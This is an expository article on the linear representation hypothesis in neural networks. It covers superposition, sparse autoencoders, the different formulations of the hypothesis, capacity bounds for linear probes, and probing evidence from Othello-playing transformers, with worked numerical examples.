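# The Linear Representation Hypothesis and Its Test by Crosscoders and Compact Proofs

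## Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each property of the input that a neural network works with corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. Several properties can be present at once because their directions add. If this is right, it raises the question of how to check whether a list of such directions explains the network or only describes its internal numbers.

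Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internals compute its output. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) adopts a strict standard for understanding a model: someone who understands it well should be able to prove that it performs well, and better understanding should allow a shorter proof.

### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

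The pass begins with the embedding, a learned table that assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ can be anywhere from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. Each later part of the network reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in, while the stream itself does no processing. The stream at any layer therefore equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

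An activation is the vector of $d$ numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token position. It is a point in a $d$-dimensional space called the activation space.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The head takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of other positions, scales the results, and converts them into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights determine how much information the position receives from each of the others. The head then writes the weighted sum of the values to the stream. For example, a head could carry the fact that a subject is plural from the noun to the position where the verb is due.

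The second block is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which treats each position separately. If $h$ is the vector it reads, it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}h + b_{in}) + b_{out}.$$

The matrix $W_{in}$ has one row per neuron, and the block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of its row with $h$ and adds its bias, a fixed number from $b_{in}$. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, so 3 stays 3 and −2 becomes 0. Each neuron's output multiplies its own column of $W_{out}$, and the block adds the sum of these scaled columns, plus $b_{out}$, to the stream. ReLU is the only step that is not affine (linear plus a constant), so without it the block would reduce to one matrix and one bias.

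This is the classic form of the MLP, but newer models such as Llama 3 use gated variants, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The survey's formulas also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block, on the ground that for a fixed input one can fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many positions.

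### Features and directions

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both pictures of cats and pictures of cars.

There is no reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything. If you rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the coordinates would change but the model would behave identically. Neurons inside an MLP differ because ReLU acts on each of them separately, which singles out their axes.

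Interpretability researchers therefore speak of features rather than neurons, though they disagree about what a feature is. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify as much as "cat" does. The second counts only properties that humans understand, but a network that predicts protein folding might rely on a chemical structure nobody has named. They lean towards the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves prefer to define features as irreducible, meaning that they do not break down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition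 that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

These definitions roughly agree that a feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. Their differences matter because whether a representation counts as linear depends on which properties one treats as features.

A direction is easier to define. Give feature $i$ a vector $w_i$ of length 1 and let $x_i$ be the strength with which the feature is present. A linear representation then holds the activation

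$$a = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + x_3w_3 + \dots$$

and the natural way to read feature $i$ back is the dot product $w_i \cdot a$. If the directions are at right angles, the reading is exact. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", leads to "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of their own.

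Under the hypothesis, only the step from features to activations is linear; the features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the text. One reason to expect this step to be linear is that an MLP neuron starts by taking a dot product, so it can read a linearly stored feature directly, while a feature stored in some other format would take the network several layers to decode. The hypothesis has weaker and stronger versions, depending on whether it covers some features or all of them.

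### More features than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. In the proposed solution, called superposition, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal.

The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart at $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The dot product of any two is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. So if feature 2 is active at strength 1 and feature 1 is absent, reading feature 1 gives −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference.

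| Features active at strength 1 | Activation | Readings of 1, 2, 3 | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference. When two are active, each is recovered at half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active.

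Whether the arrangement is good therefore depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently and always at strength 1. Two or more are then active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, and the average squared error of the readings is about 0.00015. Keeping two features at right angles and dropping the third gives an error of 0.01, about 66 times as large. If each feature were active on 80% of inputs, the triangle would have the larger error, 1.7 compared with 0.8 for dropping one feature. Sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active, makes interference tolerable.

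Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether gradient descent finds such arrangements. Their toy model maps a vector of $n$ artificial features to fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$ and is trained to reconstruct it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$. They varied the sparsity, which is how often each feature is zero. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a model trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle above.

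A purely linear version of the model gains nothing by representing more features than it has dimensions. Its loss contains a penalty for each feature it fails to represent and a penalty $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ for each overlapping pair. Dropping one of three equal features gives a loss of 1, while the triangle gives 1.5, and shrinking the triangle's vectors lowers this to 1 at best. With ReLU, negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active. Neighbouring features in the pentagon interfere positively, at about 0.31, so the trained model learned a slightly negative bias that cuts off small false readings, and it lengthened its vectors to compensate.

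The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another, within some fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) accordingly treats the ability of $d$ neurons to hold many more than $d$ features as a central consequence that people have drawn from the linear representation hypothesis.

Whether large language models use superposition is less certain than the toy models might suggest. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their toy-model results carry over to real networks. We would expect superposition to produce polysemantic neurons, but finding such neurons does not establish superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

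### Recovering the directions

In the toy model the experimenter chose the features. In a real model nobody knows them, and all one has is a large collection of activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for guessing the directions from the activations alone. It is a small separate network, trained on the activations of one layer of the model under study:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,u + b_{dec}.$$

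The encoder turns an activation $a$ with $d$ entries into a vector $u$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is usually several times $d$. Each entry is a latent, and the hope is that each latent corresponds to one feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{dec}$. These columns are the learned directions; *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as a dictionary into which the SAE decomposes the activation. Training minimises the average over many activations of

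$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert u\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the square of the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the real activation and the decoded one. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient, so they use the sum instead. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually also fix the length of each decoder column at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the second term by shrinking every latent and lengthening every column, without becoming sparser.

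The third quantity to choose is the dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application of the method to language models, sets it as a ratio to the activation dimension. Barez and colleagues list reported ratios from 2 to 16, depending on the layer. For a 768-dimensional stream, a ratio of 8 gives 6,144 latents.

Reconstruction error, sparsity and dictionary size have to be judged together. A dictionary of $2d$ directions, one for each way along each coordinate axis, reconstructs every activation perfectly, but it keeps about $d$ latents active at a time and is uninformative. A dictionary with one direction for every activation in the data would need only one active latent per token, but it would be as large as the dataset.

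A dictionary can score well on all three and still have the wrong directions. In the triangle example, suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. A dictionary with the three true directions represents this activation with two latents, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. Because $w_1 + w_2$ also has length 1, a dictionary with a fourth direction pointing that way needs only one latent, at a penalty of $\lambda$. If the two features often occur together, training may add a latent for the combination to reduce the penalty, even if the network never treats the combination as a single feature.

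The penalty distorts strengths as well. If a single feature is present at strength $s$, the latent value $u$ that minimises $(s-u)^2 + \lambda u$ is $s - \lambda/2$, which is too low. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this systematic underestimation "shrinkage". To reduce it, they decide whether a latent is active separately from estimating its strength, and apply the penalty only to the decision. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, they needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Other SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the largest latents, either $k$ for each activation or an average of $k$ per activation over a batch.

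Other failures concern the dictionary itself. According to Barez and colleagues, 10 to 50% of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE may never or almost never activate. A latent for a general property can also fail to activate where a more specific latent does. For example, a latent for words starting with S may not respond to "short" because another latent covers that word. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents, which is the most troubling finding for anyone who hopes to identify the network's own features. Classical dictionary learning can recover the true directions under certain conditions, which require the directions to overlap little, but activations of large language models probably do not meet them.

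Besides measuring reconstruction error, researchers can replace the real activation with the decoded one and measure how much the model's loss rises. This catches an SAE that misses something small but important, but it still treats the rest of the network as a black box. The next MLP receives the activation rather than a list of latents and passes it through $W_{in}$ and ReLU, and nothing in the SAE's loss constrains what ReLU does to a sum of directions. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also points out that an SAE covers a single layer and does not explain how its activations arose or what the network then does with them. Crosscoders are an attempt to address this by describing many layers with one shared set of latents.

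## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Several different claims go by the name "linear representation hypothesis", and evidence for one of them can leave the others open.

### From word vectors to a hypothesis

The idea began in 2013 with the "king" and "queen" arithmetic of Mikolov and colleagues, whose word vectors came from recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time. One can also write it as a comparison of two pairs:

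$$\mathrm{emb}(\text{king}) - \mathrm{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \mathrm{emb}(\text{man}) - \mathrm{emb}(\text{woman}),$$

where $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ is the vector for the word $x$. A sum of feature vectors would explain this. If the vector for "king" is the sum of vectors for person, royal and male, and the other three words follow the same pattern, then everything except gender cancels on both sides, leaving male minus female.

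The inference from the equation back to the hypothesis is weaker. The equation shows that the contrast from male to female has the same direction for two pairs of words. It does not show that "male" has its own vector, and it is not evidence about the other properties of the four words.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper about the idea that people picture numbers along a line. They credit Elhage and colleagues with popularising the term in machine learning in 2022. They count two new papers using it that year and 447 in 2025.

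Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation in terms of features whose meanings do not depend on the values of the other features. Linearity means that the activation follows the formula $a = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + \dots$ from the previous section, which *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives as the whole hypothesis.

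Elhage and colleagues give two reasons to expect linearity, besides the fact that a neuron can easily read a direction. First, a neuron that matches its input against a template fires more strongly when the match is better, so its output is already a direction with a strength. Second, whatever a layer learns to do with a direction, it will do wherever that direction appears, so the network can generalise from fewer examples. These reasons explain why linear storage would suit a network, but they don't establish whether trained networks use it for everything.

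### One direction per feature, or features that add

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 definition, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional, so a feature can vary only in strength. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that the network combines features by adding their vectors and makes a feature stronger by scaling its vector.

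A representation can add and scale properly without having one-dimensional features. Let feature $i$ take a value $p_i$ and give each possible value its own vector $\varphi_i(p_i)$. The activation is then

$$a = s_1\varphi_1(p_1) + s_2\varphi_2(p_2) + \dots,$$

where $s_i$ is the intensity. If every feature has only one possible value, this is the 2022 formula again. But suppose the feature is the day of the week, and $\varphi$ places the seven days at equal steps around a circle. Doubling the vector for Tuesday moves it further from the centre at the same angle, so it still means Tuesday. To get to Wednesday, the network has to rotate the vector by about 51 degrees.

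Conversely, scaling can change what a representation stands for even when the representation has only one dimension. Suppose a network stored the days of the week along a single direction, at distances from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. Doubling the vector for Tuesday would then give the vector for Thursday.

Olah thinks that adding and scaling matter more than having one dimension. If some features turn out to be multidimensional, he expects most interpretability methods to survive with small changes. If features do not add, researchers would have to rethink even how they interpret a network's weights. The reason is that a matrix $W$ applied to a sum gives the sum of its effects,

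$$W(s_1\varphi_1 + s_2\varphi_2) = s_1W\varphi_1 + s_2W\varphi_2,$$

so one can ask what a weight matrix does to one feature without knowing which others are present.

Finding a direction for "Tuesday" does not settle whether the network has seven day features or one circular feature, because even if the days form a circle, all the scaled copies of Tuesday's vector lie along one ray. Olah suggested looking for continuity. If the network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a single feature. He was not confident that any of these definitions would last.

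### Presence and value

The days stored along a line break the scaling rule only if the feature is "it is Tuesday". If the feature is the number of the day, the same representation is perfectly linear. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, have terms for this difference. With $h(x)$ as the activation for input $x$, a presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect:

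$$w \cdot h(x) + b > 0 \quad \text{exactly when the property holds.}$$

A value-coding feature is a quantity $v(x)$ that a linear function can recover:

$$w \cdot h(x) + b \approx v(x).$$

In the example, the day's number is a value-coding feature. "Tuesday" is not a presence-coding feature, because no single threshold separates Tuesday (2) from both Monday (1) and Wednesday (3).

Value-coding features can produce shapes that look like evidence against one-dimensional features. If a network stores the sine and cosine of an angle along two directions, a plot of its activations shows a circle, even though each direction encodes a single number. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to work out the relative positions of US cities and found that two value-coding directions held the cities' coordinates, so plotting the cities along them gave a map of the country.

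A presence-coding circle arises differently. In another of their models, trained to compress lists of the words in a passage, the twelve months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. A circle alone is therefore not enough to determine which features a network has. One also needs to know whether the properties occur together in the data and what the network computes with them.

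### Some features or all of them

In a 2024 essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind separates two claims about how many of the features a network uses are linear, meaning stored as directions. The weak hypothesis is that some or many of them are linear. The strong hypothesis is that all or the vast majority are.

Smith's qualification "or the vast majority" makes the strong hypothesis harder to refute. Lee and colleagues quote the hypothesis as a claim about all features, which a single nonlinear feature would refute, and they list several candidates. To refute Smith's wording, a critic would have to show that nonlinear features make up a sizeable share of the total, and there is no agreed list of features to count. The weak hypothesis is even harder to refute, because failing to find a direction for one feature doesn't rule out directions for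 others. Lee and colleagues think most papers rely on the weak version, and they doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis.

Smith considers the weak version well supported, but he argues that a long list of linear features is poor evidence for the strong version. Researchers have good tools for finding directions and have found many, but this does not show that the unexplained parts of the network work the same way.

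Counting features is difficult even in a simple case. Smith imagines a network that represents three colours and three shapes by adding one colour vector to one shape vector. This gives six features, two of which are active at a time. But one could also list nine features, such as "red square" and "blue circle", with one active at a time, where the vector for each is the sum of its colour and shape vectors. The formula for a linear representation holds for both lists.

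Smith also separates the strong hypothesis from the assumption that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. For example, a network might use a direction to count how often it has repeated some internal step. This feature would be linear but correspond to nothing in the input or output. A network may also encode knowledge without storing it as a feature. A chess program can move its knights correctly because of how its parts work together, without any vector that represents the rule for moving knights.

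### Concepts as pairs of words

Victor Veitch says in his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that he quickly turned from asking whether the hypothesis was true to working out what it meant. This led to a formal account by Park, Choe and Veitch. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, the account defines a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen".

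The account applies to the last step of a language model. Here $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ is the final vector for the text $x$, $\mathrm{unemb}(y)$ is the unembedding vector for the word $y$, and

$$P(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{emb}(x)^T\,\mathrm{unemb}(y)\big),$$

where softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the ratio for one pair gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \mathrm{emb}(x)\cdot\big(\mathrm{unemb}(\text{queen}) - \mathrm{unemb}(\text{king})\big).$$

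The model's preference between two words is therefore always a linear function of its final vector, whether or not it has a gender feature. The hypothesis adds that the pairs of a concept behave alike, and Park and colleagues state this in three ways:

- **Subspace:** the differences between the words of all pairs lie in one shared subspace. In the simplest case, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" point in the same direction.
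- **Measurement:** a linear probe, which is a dot product with a fixed vector, can measure the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept.

Suppose an intervention adds a vector $v$ to the final activation, and $v$ has a dot product of 2 with the difference between "queen" and "king". The odds of "queen" against "king" then rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. If the differences for all gender pairs are parallel, the same $v$ shifts all of them towards the feminine word. To change gender alone, $v$ should also have a dot product of 0 with the difference between "king" and its French translation "roi".

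The vector that measures a concept can differ from the vector that changes it. Multiplying every final activation by an invertible matrix, and compensating in the unembedding vectors, leaves every probability the same but can change the angles between vectors. For example, two unembedding vectors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) could become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, so the ordinary angle between unembedding vectors means little. Park and colleagues choose a different inner product, the rule for computing lengths and angles, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. With this causal inner product, the three statements become versions of a single one.

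This version has the clearest link to behaviour, but its scope is narrow. The derivation needs the vector that goes directly into the unembedding, so it gives no guarantee about earlier layers. It also needs pairs of words that differ in only one concept. Researchers have found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a large language model, but "Golden Gate Bridge" has no obvious counterpart of this kind.

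### Storing a feature and reading it back

Can the next layer recover a feature from the sum? Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng treat this as a claim of its own in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. In their framework, a feature is any function $z_i$ that assigns a number to each text $\ell$, so features exist independently of the model. The activation for the text is $f(\ell)$. Linear representation requires vectors $a_1, \dots, a_m$ such that

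$$f(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\,a_i.$$

Linear accessibility requires a probe vector $b_i$ for each feature such that

$$\left|\langle b_i, f(\ell)\rangle - z_i(\ell)\right| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every text } \ell \text{ in a set } S,$$

where $\langle b, f\rangle$ is the dot product and $\epsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept.

A network can satisfy the first condition and fail the second. Suppose one neuron stores a colour and a shape, each numbered from 0 to 9, as the colour plus a tenth of the shape. An activation of 2.3 then means colour 2 and shape 3. This is a linear representation of two features, and a decoder that splits the number at the decimal point recovers both exactly. But a linear probe can only multiply the activation by a constant, so it cannot isolate the shape.

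Accessibility can also distinguish Smith's two lists. The vectors for "red square" and "blue circle" have the same sum as those for "red circle" and "blue square", so any linear probe's readings for the two pairs must also have equal sums. A correct probe for "red square" would read 1 and 0 for the first pair and 0 and 0 for the second, so no linear probe can be exact. The smallest achievable error is 0.25. If the colour and shape vectors are linearly independent, linear probes can read all six colours and shapes exactly, so only the shorter list is fully accessible.

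To see what accessibility demands in general, expand the reading of feature $i$:

$$\langle b_i, f(\ell)\rangle = z_i(\ell)\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j(\ell)\langle b_i, a_j\rangle.$$

The product $\langle b_i, a_i\rangle$ must be close to 1, and the interference from the other features must be small. So each probe vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors need not be orthogonal to one another. For example, suppose the representation vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", which are about 53 degrees apart. The probes (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" read both features without error.

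This clears up a confusion about sparse autoencoders. The encoder and decoder vectors of a latent often differ, and researchers have asked which is the true direction. The decoder vectors serve as representation vectors and the encoder vectors as probes. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng construct cases in which all representation vectors are almost parallel and each is almost orthogonal to its own probe. They do this by adding one large shared vector to all the representation vectors and another, nearly orthogonal to it, to all the probes. If no vector can be longer than 1 and the error goes to zero, these arrangements disappear, and each feature has one direction, orthogonal to all the others.

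### How many dimensions it takes

The two claims lead to different answers about how many features fit into $d$ dimensions. Suppose there are $m$ features with values between −1 and 1, and at most $k$ of them are nonzero at once. If any decoder is allowed, classical results on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, show that

$$d = O\!\left(k\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

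dimensions are enough for exact recovery. The notation $O$ means "at most a constant multiple of". The decoder searches all feature vectors that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This search is not a linear operation.

For linear probes, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that

$$d = O_\epsilon\!\left(k^2\log m\right)$$

dimensions suffice and that

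$$d = \Omega_\epsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

are necessary, provided that $\epsilon > k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{m}$. Here $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of", and the subscript indicates that the constant depends on $\epsilon$. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with $d$. The difference is in $k$: the cost of having more features active at once is roughly quadratic for linear probes and linear for an unrestricted decoder.

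The proof that $k^2\log m$ dimensions suffice uses random directions. Give each feature a vector whose entries are $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random, and use the same vector as its probe. If every pair of vectors has a dot product below $\epsilon/k$ in absolute value, then $k$ active features can cause a total interference of at most $k \cdot \epsilon/k = \epsilon$. A standard probability bound shows that some choice of signs achieves this once

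$$d \geq \frac{4k^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln m.$$

For a million features with ten active at once and an allowed error of 0.5, the formula gives $1{,}600 \times 13.8$, or about 22,100 dimensions, which is about 45 features per dimension. An error of 0.5 is just small enough to tell a feature at strength 1 from an absent one. The table compares this case with two others at the same error. Its last two columns leave out unknown constant factors, so they show how the requirements grow but not how large they are.

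| Features $m$ | Active $k$ | Dimensions that suffice for linear probes | Growth of the lower bound, $\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\ln\frac{m}{k}$ | Growth for any decoder, $k\ln\frac{m}{k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 22,100 | 500 | 115 |
| 10 million | 10 | 25,800 | 600 | 138 |
| 1 million | 20 | 88,400 | 1,440 | 216 |

Having ten times as many features costs about 17% more dimensions, while having twice as many active at once costs four times as many.

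The proof of the lower bound starts from the matrix of all products $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most $d$. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng apply the theorem to every sufficiently large subset of the features, so each subset contains an interfering pair. A result from graph theory then shows that many such pairs exist and that at least one probe must interfere with $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these features push the reading in the same direction. A text in which only $k$ of those are active, all at full strength, gives an error above $\epsilon$.

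Adding a bias and a ReLU to the dot product does not help much. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, and a neuron should fire only when its feature is present. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and otherwise preserves their order, so the neuron can separate the two cases only if its dot product already does. The lower bound therefore still holds for $k < \sqrt m$. A single MLP neuron cannot do what the compressed-sensing decoder does, although several layers together might.

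These numbers are not estimates of an actual model's capacity. With 100 active features instead of ten, the random construction would need 2.2 million dimensions for a million features, more than the million needed to give each feature its own dimension. The lower bound does not apply in that case, because its condition on $\epsilon$ fails. Both theorems concern the worst combination of active features. In the example with 22,100 dimensions, the interference from ten features at full strength is typically around $\sqrt{10/22{,}100}$, or 0.02, far below the guaranteed bound of 0.5. Prieto and colleagues use an average criterion, under which a linear decoder has to account for nearly all of a feature's variance over the data. A network could meet this criterion and still have large decoding errors on rare combinations of features.

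### A stored radius and a needed area

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who proposed testing the hypothesis with crosscoders and proofs, use a stronger version of it. They require the residual stream to encode features explicitly as well as linearly. In their example, a model that has to work with areas should store the area itself in the stream, not just a radius from which a later step could compute it.

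Suppose the stream stores only the radius $r$ of a circle, as $r\,w_r$. The area is $\pi r^2$, and an affine readout of the stream has the form $\alpha r + \beta$. If the only radii that ever occur are 1 and 2, the areas are $\pi$ and $4\pi$, and the readout

$$3\pi r - 2\pi$$

is exact for both. A researcher who tested only these inputs would conclude that the model stores area linearly. For a radius of 3, however, the readout gives $7\pi$, while the true area is $9\pi$. No other choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fits all three, because the area grows by $3\pi$ from the first radius to the second and by $5\pi$ from the second to the third. The best compromise, $4\pi r - 3.5\pi$, is off by $\pi/2$ at each radius.

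For a narrow range of inputs, the error can be too small to notice. Between radii of 2 and 2.1, the areas are about 13 and the best affine readout is wrong by at most 0.004. Almost any smooth function looks linear over a short enough range, so a claim that a model stores a feature linearly has to specify the inputs. In the framework of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, the set $S$ specifies them. Prieto and colleagues likewise define the hypothesis for a given list of properties and a given data distribution. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that such a claim is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the evaluation dataset.

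With the word "explicitly", Gross and Agrawal's version requires a direction for each quantity the model has to work with. If later layers use the area, the area needs its own direction, even though the model stores the radius linearly. Without this requirement, a defender of the hypothesis could call the radius the real feature. With enough freedom to redefine features, one could defend almost any representation this way. Elhage and colleagues concede that even their examples of nonlinear representations count as linear if one admits more exotic features. The requirement makes the hypothesis easier to refute, though one still has to decide which quantities a layer uses.

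None of these versions claims that the network computes linearly. An MLP block with two neurons can turn the stored radius into an area for the radii 1, 2 and 3:

$$3\pi\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r) + 2\pi\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 2) - 2\pi.$$

This gives $\pi$, $4\pi$ and $9\pi$. If the block writes the result along a new direction $w_A$, the stream contains $r\,w_r + \pi r^2\,w_A$. The stream stores the radius linearly before the block and both the radius and the area linearly after it, but the block must compute the area nonlinearly, since no affine map produces these three areas from the radius.

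The additive structure of the residual stream does not establish the linear representation hypothesis either. Each layer may add any function of its input, so a sum over layers need not also be a sum over features.

Even perfect linear storage does not determine what a layer does when several features are present. For example, suppose a neuron has a bias of −2, one feature adds 1 to its input, and another adds 1.5. The neuron outputs 0 if only one feature is present, but 0.5 if both are. Gross and Agrawal therefore need a separate premise, the linear interaction assumption, that a layer's effect on a sum of features is close to the sum of its effects on each one.

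## The evidence for and against linear features

Whether a layer treats several features separately matters only if the network stores them as directions. Most of the evidence about how networks store features comes from linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders. Nearly all of it concerns particular features in particular models, so it supports the weak hypothesis much better than the strong one.

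### Linear probes and the Othello board

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, without changing the network. If the probe works on new inputs, the property is linearly accessible on that kind of data.

An influential test used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style transformer to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The network never saw a board, and they wanted to know whether its activations still contained the position. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), they trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify it as black, white or blank. Probes with a hidden layer were accurate, but linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to store the board in a nonlinear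 form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe could then read the board. Lee and colleagues report accuracies of 62 to 75% for the old labels and 99% for the new ones at the fourth layer. For comparison, a three-state probe that recognised blank squares and guessed the colours would score 75% on a half-full board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a similar experiment, in which accuracy for the new labels rose with depth from 90.8% to 99.5%.

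Some algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is then black when $mt = 1$ and white when $mt = -1$. Suppose the network stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions. A linear probe can compute only $\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$. If all four combinations of $m$ and $t$ are equally common, the product $mt$ is uncorrelated with both, so the best fit is a constant and a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than guessing the colour. Even with the best possible threshold, a linear probe gets only three of the four combinations right, while a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

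Nanda and colleagues also predictably changed the network's moves by adding vectors to its activations, so the network uses these directions. The result supports both linear accessibility and the intervention version of the hypothesis for one set of features in a small model of a game with exact rules.

The Othello result also shows that an apparent counterexample may only reflect how the features were defined, since the same activations looked nonlinear under one definition and linear under another. There was an independent reason to prefer the new definition, because the legality of a move depends on where each player's discs are, not on their absolute colour.

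Probes have since found many linear features in language models. Lee and colleagues list features for the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in Llama 2 and Pythia, for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 small and Pythia, and for political perspective in three 7-billion-parameter models.

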